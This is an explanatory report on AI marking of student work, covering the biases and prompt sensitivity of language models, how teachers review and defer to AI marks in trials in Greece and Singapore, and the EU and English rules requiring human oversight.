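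Some of this pattern would appear even if the AI had no such tendency. An essay with a very high human mark probably had some luck with its marker, so any second marker will tend to give it a lower mark. But such luck can hardly explain a fall from 732 top marks to three, because a second human marker would give top marks to some other essays instead.

Some models give extreme marks. *Man vs Machine* (Chevalier, Orzech and Stankov, 2024) found that ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 gave economics coursework more extreme marks than a human marker did. Among Alexander's models, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave full marks to 51% of the AI-written projects it graded in the main experiment, while Opus 5.5 never gave a mark above 94%.

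When a model pulls marks towards the middle, it marks strong pupils too harshly and weak pupils too leniently. The Greek experiment used the same pairings. A tool that is unbiased on average could therefore still make harsh errors on strong pupils' work, which teachers corrected less when the marks were labelled as an algorithm's.

The comment beside an AI mark may not alert the teacher to a weak answer. In Zhao and colleagues' study, more than 80% of the models' comments were positive in tone, and the tone hardly changed with the quality of the answer. For the weakest answers, instructors pointed out a misconception in 31.5% of their comments, compared with only 5% to 7% for the models.

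### Errors by student group

GPT-4o marked Asian American students' essays about 1.1 points lower than human markers did, compared with about 0.9 points lower for white, Black and Hispanic students. ETS gave the model no information about students' ethnicity. The Asian American students had the highest human marks, averaging 4.3 against 3.7 for all essays, so FutureEd asks whether the extra penalty was connected to high achievement.

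The averages fit that explanation. If GPT-4o's marks rose by only two thirds of a point for each extra point from the human markers, a group 0.6 points above the average would lose an extra 0.2 points, roughly the difference observed. The students still lose those marks even if achievement explains the whole difference. A better test of the explanation would compare students from different groups whose essays received the same human mark.

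Chevalier and colleagues found no bias against any socio-demographic group in their economics coursework, but their main experiment had only 110 students, so a small bias would be hard to detect.

Writing style is another possible source of unequal errors. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether two models marked work differently when its style changed, for example to informal phrasing. The effect was severe for essays. It was small for mathematics, but the models gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers, which left little room for a style penalty to appear. Pupils who write less formally could lose marks on essays even if a model is given no other information about them.

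### How much the instructions matter

A teacher can't look up a model's bias and subtract it, because the bias may change with the prompt. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, giving the same model marked examples reduced its harshness on essays from 14 points to 2.

In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues ran the broadest test of prompts. They tried 27 prompts on each of three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) for marking 153 psychology essays from three British universities. The prompts varied in how much of the rubric they included, whether they described the usual spread of marks, and how they told the model to reach its mark.

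The researchers measured error as the square root of the average squared difference from the human mark. At the first university, the best combination of model and prompt had an error of 5.84 marks out of 100 and the worst had 10.94. Giving every essay the average mark would have produced an error of 6.95. The worst combination also had a larger error than this rule at the other two universities.

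These gaps overstate the effect of wording alone, because the best and worst combinations at each university used different models. The researchers also chose these combinations using the same essays they used to measure the error, which exaggerates the difference. The error measure combines constant bias with scatter, so it doesn't show whether a bad prompt made the marks harsh or lenient.

Of the types of instruction, the amount of rubric made the largest difference for Gemini, while the method of reaching a mark mattered most for GPT and Claude. A prompt that works well at one university may not work at another. The best combination of model and prompt at the first university and the worst at the second both used Gemini, and their prompts differed mainly in a warning against bunching marks in the middle.

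A model's marks can also depend on what it marked earlier in the same session. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found this effect in marks for advanced software engineering courses, and recommends marking each submission in a separate session. A teacher who pastes a whole class's essays into one conversation may therefore get marks that depend on the order of the essays.

### An illustration of the added error

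No study shows what share of the AI marks that teachers see are three points too low out of ten. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30% are, and that the algorithm's label adds 0.3 points to the gap on each of those scripts, as it did in Greece. The added error is then

0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09 points per script

In a group of 100 pupils, this comes to 9 points, all lost by the 30 whose suggested marks were too low. If teachers either corrected a mark completely or left it alone, the whole loss would fall on three pupils, who would each end up three points short because their suggested marks were labelled "algorithm" rather than "colleague". Using the 95% interval for the Greek estimate, the average loss per pupil would be between 0.03 and 0.15 points.

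These figures cover only what the label adds. When a harsh suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, the Greek teachers still left an average gap of about 1.4 points, which would come to 0.42 points per script in this example. That is more than four times what the label adds, though some of the gap might remain if teachers saw no suggestion.

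## How schools review AI marks, and what the rules ask of teachers

When a teacher reviews an AI's mark, an error reaches the pupil only if the teacher misses it or leaves it uncorrected. Many teachers already review AI marks. iAfrica's *Two in Three Learners Use AI Chatbots to Prepare for Exams* (2026) describes an Oxford University Press survey in South Africa, Brazil, the UK and Hong Kong, in which 56% of teachers said they use chatbots for marking. That use could range from drafting a comment to accepting a final mark.

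### What the Greek teachers said about AI

At the end of their experiment, Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers about their own use of AI. Of these teachers, 48% used generative AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, and 26% had never tried it. While 41% advised students to experiment with it, only 16% actively encouraged other teachers to use it.

They were less positive about letting it grade. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged 0.03 on whether AI can grade fairly, −1.03 on their willingness to let it grade, and −1.33 on whether this is ethically acceptable. The standard deviations were around 3, so teachers disagreed widely. If the answers followed a bell curve, about three in ten teachers would have been at least slightly willing to let AI grade.

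Ethical acceptability scored lower than fairness, so inaccurate marks can't be the teachers' only objection. One teacher asked whether AI could know that a pupil had been ill, or had missed lessons because teachers were absent. Others mentioned learning difficulties, abuse and parents' drug addiction. One wondered how to grade a child from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. Most of the reservations were ethical, so Goulas and colleagues infer that greater accuracy alone is unlikely to persuade these teachers.

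The experiment may have affected these answers. Comparing teachers who had just seen the algorithm's label with those who had seen the colleague's would show whether the experiment lowered their opinion of AI.

### How teachers can distrust AI and still defer to it

The same teachers corrected a harsh mark less when it was labelled as an algorithm's. This conflicts less with their survey answers than it seems to, because the survey was about whether AI should grade at all, and the experiment was about what mark one answer deserved. The teachers' most common objection to AI grading concerned circumstances such as illness or a difficult home. The exercise mentioned no such circumstances, so that objection gave them no reason to change the 5.

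A teacher also has to distrust a suggestion very strongly before it stops influencing her mark. Suppose she would have given the strong answer an 8 on her own, but she sees a 5 from an algorithm she distrusts and gives it a weight of 0.2. She enters 7.4, so the pupil loses 0.6 of a mark even though she mostly ignored the algorithm.

The averages may also reflect different groups of teachers. Teachers who object to AI grading may have fully corrected the algorithm's mark, while those who like it let more of the error stand. Comparing each teacher's attitudes with her grading gap would help check this, although the experiment may have partly shaped those attitudes.

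### What teachers did in two trials

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, followed 19 teachers in Washington State who tried the software platform Colleague AI. The teachers set 58 assessments in 33 classrooms and collected 936 pieces of work. The platform graded a median of 92.2% of the work students submitted.

This high figure is not evidence that teachers relied on the scores, because the researchers had asked them to try the tool and students could start the AI grading themselves. Teachers complained about the scores. One found that the platform marked some students out of 20 on an assessment worth 10 points. Another said it took points off for things that were not in the rubric. Teachers thought better of the written comments, although 42% of those who returned a survey said the feedback was not useful. An English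 teacher's students asked her whether their grades were accurate, because the comments were so positive and the scores so low.

Tian and colleagues used the platform's logs to count assignments, submissions and resubmissions, and to see whether teachers returned feedback through the platform. To measure how teachers reviewed the AI scores, they would also have needed to compare each one with the teacher's final score.

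Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026), in *Smarter Together*, recorded whether teachers kept or changed AI marks in a timed trial, not in ordinary schoolwork. Their system, TC-MAG, marks short answers to primary school mathematics questions from Singapore. Fourteen teachers, with an average of 12 years' experience, were each given 32 answers. They could mark each answer without seeing the AI's mark, or look at the AI's mark and then accept or change it. The AI's mark came with a high or low confidence tag and either a step-by-step explanation or a summary. The researchers balanced the answers between correct and incorrect AI marks, so errors were probably far more common than in normal use.

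| Explanation and confidence tag | Answers on which teachers accepted the AI's mark | Wrong AI marks kept | Correct AI marks changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, high | 84% | 43% | 5% |
| Step by step, low | 48% | 38% | 14% |
| Summary, high | 73% | 36% | 13% |
| Summary, low | 38% | 31% | 36% |

The last two columns cover only answers where teachers chose to see the AI's mark. Even when a wrong mark was tagged as low confidence, teachers kept it about a third of the time.

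The trial was small, with 14 teachers and 32 answers giving 448 decisions, or 112 for each row. If half the AI marks were wrong, each percentage for wrong marks is based on at most 56 decisions, so the range from 31% to 43% could easily be due to chance. The difference between 5% and 36% for correct marks is much clearer. The rates also combine marks that teachers raised with marks they lowered, so they don't show whether teachers were slower to correct marks that were too harsh, as teachers in Greece were. Two of the three researchers work for Geniebook, an education company, and the teachers worked for the researchers' partner company in the study.

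Teachers' behaviour again differed from their stated attitudes. They reported slightly more trust in the summaries, but accepted more marks when they saw the step-by-step explanations. In interviews, they said their decisions often depended on effort. If an answer looked quick to mark and the tag was high, they accepted the AI's mark because that was faster. One teacher valued the detailed steps mainly as a record to show a parent who appealed.

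### What an acceptance rate leaves out

A school that uses such a tool can easily log how often its teachers accept the AI's marks. Suppose the AI marks 1,000 scripts and gets 900 right, and that teachers behave as they did in the first row of the table. They accept 855 of the correct marks (95%) and 43 of the wrong ones (43%). In total they accept 898 marks, or about 90%, which matches the AI's accuracy.

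Teachers have kept 43 of the 100 wrong marks and overturned 45 correct ones, although their reliance looks well judged from the log. The log would look the same if they had kept 898 correct marks and no wrong ones. Recording whether teachers raise or lower marks adds useful detail, but it doesn't show which changes were improvements.

A school could tell these two cases apart by planting errors. It would change some of the AI's marks by a known amount, mix them into the ordinary marking, count how many the teachers correct, and fix the rest before any pupil sees them. It should plant equal numbers of harsh and lenient errors, but few enough that teachers don't become unusually suspicious. If teachers catch 30 out of 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 46% to 74%, so a single class would rarely provide enough data. Labelling some of the planted marks as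 a colleague's would repeat the Greek comparison in a real school.

Planted errors test teachers only on mistakes that someone thought of. To find the AI's own mistakes, the school can pick scripts at random and have another teacher mark unmarked copies. This takes more work, and the second teacher's mark isn't necessarily the fair one, so large disagreements need a third opinion. But the school can then estimate how often the AI is wrong and how often teachers make its marks worse.

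The second estimate matters because changing a wrong mark doesn't always produce a right one. On questions worth four marks, Uma and colleagues found that TC-MAG gave exactly the reference mark on 84% of answers, while teachers doing their regular marking gave it on 72%. On one-mark questions, the two matched the reference mark almost equally often.

### Sending only uncertain scripts to the teacher

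TC-MAG's confidence tags are meant to save time by directing teachers to the marks most likely to be wrong. The system uses several copies of a language model in turn. Two copies pick out the relevant marking guidelines and write a rubric, two more mark the answer separately, and another settles any disagreement between them. A final copy checks all this work for inconsistencies and tags the mark as high or low confidence.

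A school could go further and let high-confidence marks stand without review. This is safe only if those marks are rarely wrong. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, warns that current AI systems' confidence measures do not necessarily reflect their accuracy. Uma and colleagues cite earlier research in which 22% of wrong scores came with high confidence.

TC-MAG's design shows one way this can happen. Both marking copies use the same rubric, and 37% of the system's errors came from rubrics that divided up the marks wrongly. If both copies follow the same bad rubric, they may well agree, so a system that looks for inconsistencies may find none. Uma and colleagues also report that the step for settling disagreements can miss an error when both copies start from the same mistaken premise.

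These figures give a rough idea of what selective review can achieve. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 AI marks are wrong, and that the system tags 22 of those as high confidence, so nobody checks them. The other 78 go to teachers, together with, say, 200 correct marks that the system was unsure about. If teachers respond as they did to low-confidence marks with step-by-step explanations, they keep 38% of the 78 wrong marks, or about 30, and change 14% of the 200 correct ones, or 28. The pupils end up with 22 + 30 + 28 = 80 wrong marks, compared with 100 without any review.

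If the system had sent all 100 wrong marks to the teachers, the total would still be 66. Better confidence tags would therefore help less than better reviewing in this example. The totals are only illustrative because the rates come from a small timed trial. They also assume that whenever teachers changed a wrong mark, they replaced it with the right one.

A school can check the confidence tags by having teachers mark some high-confidence scripts without seeing the AI's mark or the tag. The sample has to be fairly large. In the example, 22 of the 722 high-confidence marks are wrong, and a random sample of 50 would miss all 22 about one time in five.

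### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk at every level of education. This classification places legal duties on the companies that develop a system and the organisations that use it, but does not mean that regulators have found a particular product dangerous. Article 6 exempts some tools that pose no significant risk, such as those that only improve the result of work a person has already completed. A program that checks marks a teacher has already given might qualify, provided that it doesn't profile pupils. A program that suggests a mark before the teacher decides would be much less likely to qualify.

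Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, known in the article as automation bias, particularly when the system recommends a decision that a person will take, such as what mark to give. Article 26 requires the school, as the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

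These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including marking, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Greek schools therefore do not have to meet these duties yet.

It is less clear how the duties will apply to a teacher who pastes an essay into a general chatbot. The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, and the developer may not have intended the chatbot for marking.

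### England's rules

England's rules are already in force, but they cover only regulated qualifications, such as GCSEs and A levels, not ordinary classwork. In September 2023, Ofqual told the exam boards that they may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work. Ofqual (2024) explains that its regulations require human judgement in marking decisions, and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair. The regulations define an assessor as a person. Gateway Qualifications, an awarding body, states in its notice *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* that the rule also applies when a school or college does the marking.

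The position has changed little since. In January 2026, Ofqual (2026) described AI as promising for checking human marking and training markers, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. Ofqual updated its policy paper that July, and BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces a notice stating that the regulatory approach "remains the same". Dyson (2026), in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, reported that Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, said that summer that AI is "not actually as good as you might think" at marking.

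Teachers may nevertheless use AI to help them mark coursework. In November 2026, Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots for Marking* reported a dispute over guidance from the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the exam boards. The guidance requires human supervision, and the council insists that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at a London school, objected that teachers have not been trained to mark with AI, that they can use any chatbot, and that there is no evidence general chatbots can mark fairly. The education secretary, Lucy Powell, had told Parliament that she did not believe AI had a place in marking.

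### What the rules require and what researchers have tested

Ofqual's ban on AI as a sole marker seems to rule out selective review in which high-confidence marks go straight to pupils, because no person would have judged those scripts. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, but it does not require a person to check every mark. So the same marking system might be lawful in a Greek school but break the rules for a GCSE.

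A requirement that a person makes the final decision is easy to meet without removing the AI's influence. Every teacher in the Greek experiment entered the final mark herself and could choose any number. The word "primary" in the coursework guidance sets a stricter standard, but it is hard to apply. If a chatbot suggests 5 and the teacher reads the work and enters 5, the record doesn't show whose judgement came first. Schools could make this clearer by having teachers enter their own marks before they see the AI's, although graders who mark first may make too little use of good suggestions. Ofqual favours using AI to check marks that people have already given, which also puts the human mark first.

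Uma and colleagues' trial came closest to the conditions in Article 14. The teachers knew how accurate the system was on each type of question, saw its confidence and its reasons, and could overrule it. They still kept between 31% and 43% of the wrong marks they looked at. The trial had no comparison group without this information, so it can't show whether the information helped.

Little research has tested whether making teachers aware of automation bias affects how they review automated marks. Neither Goulas and colleagues nor Uma and colleagues compared warned teachers with unwarned ones, or trained reviewers with untrained ones. A warning might make teachers reject more correct suggestions as well as more wrong ones, so a trial would need to include both.

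Williamson recommends monitoring the whole marking process, including how well people and AI work together, not just how closely the AI's marks agree with human ones. She describes several arrangements that might be possible if regulators ever allowed AI to mark first, from a human second mark on every script to experts who only monitor the statistics. In her account, the regulator has yet to settle how much human involvement would be enough.
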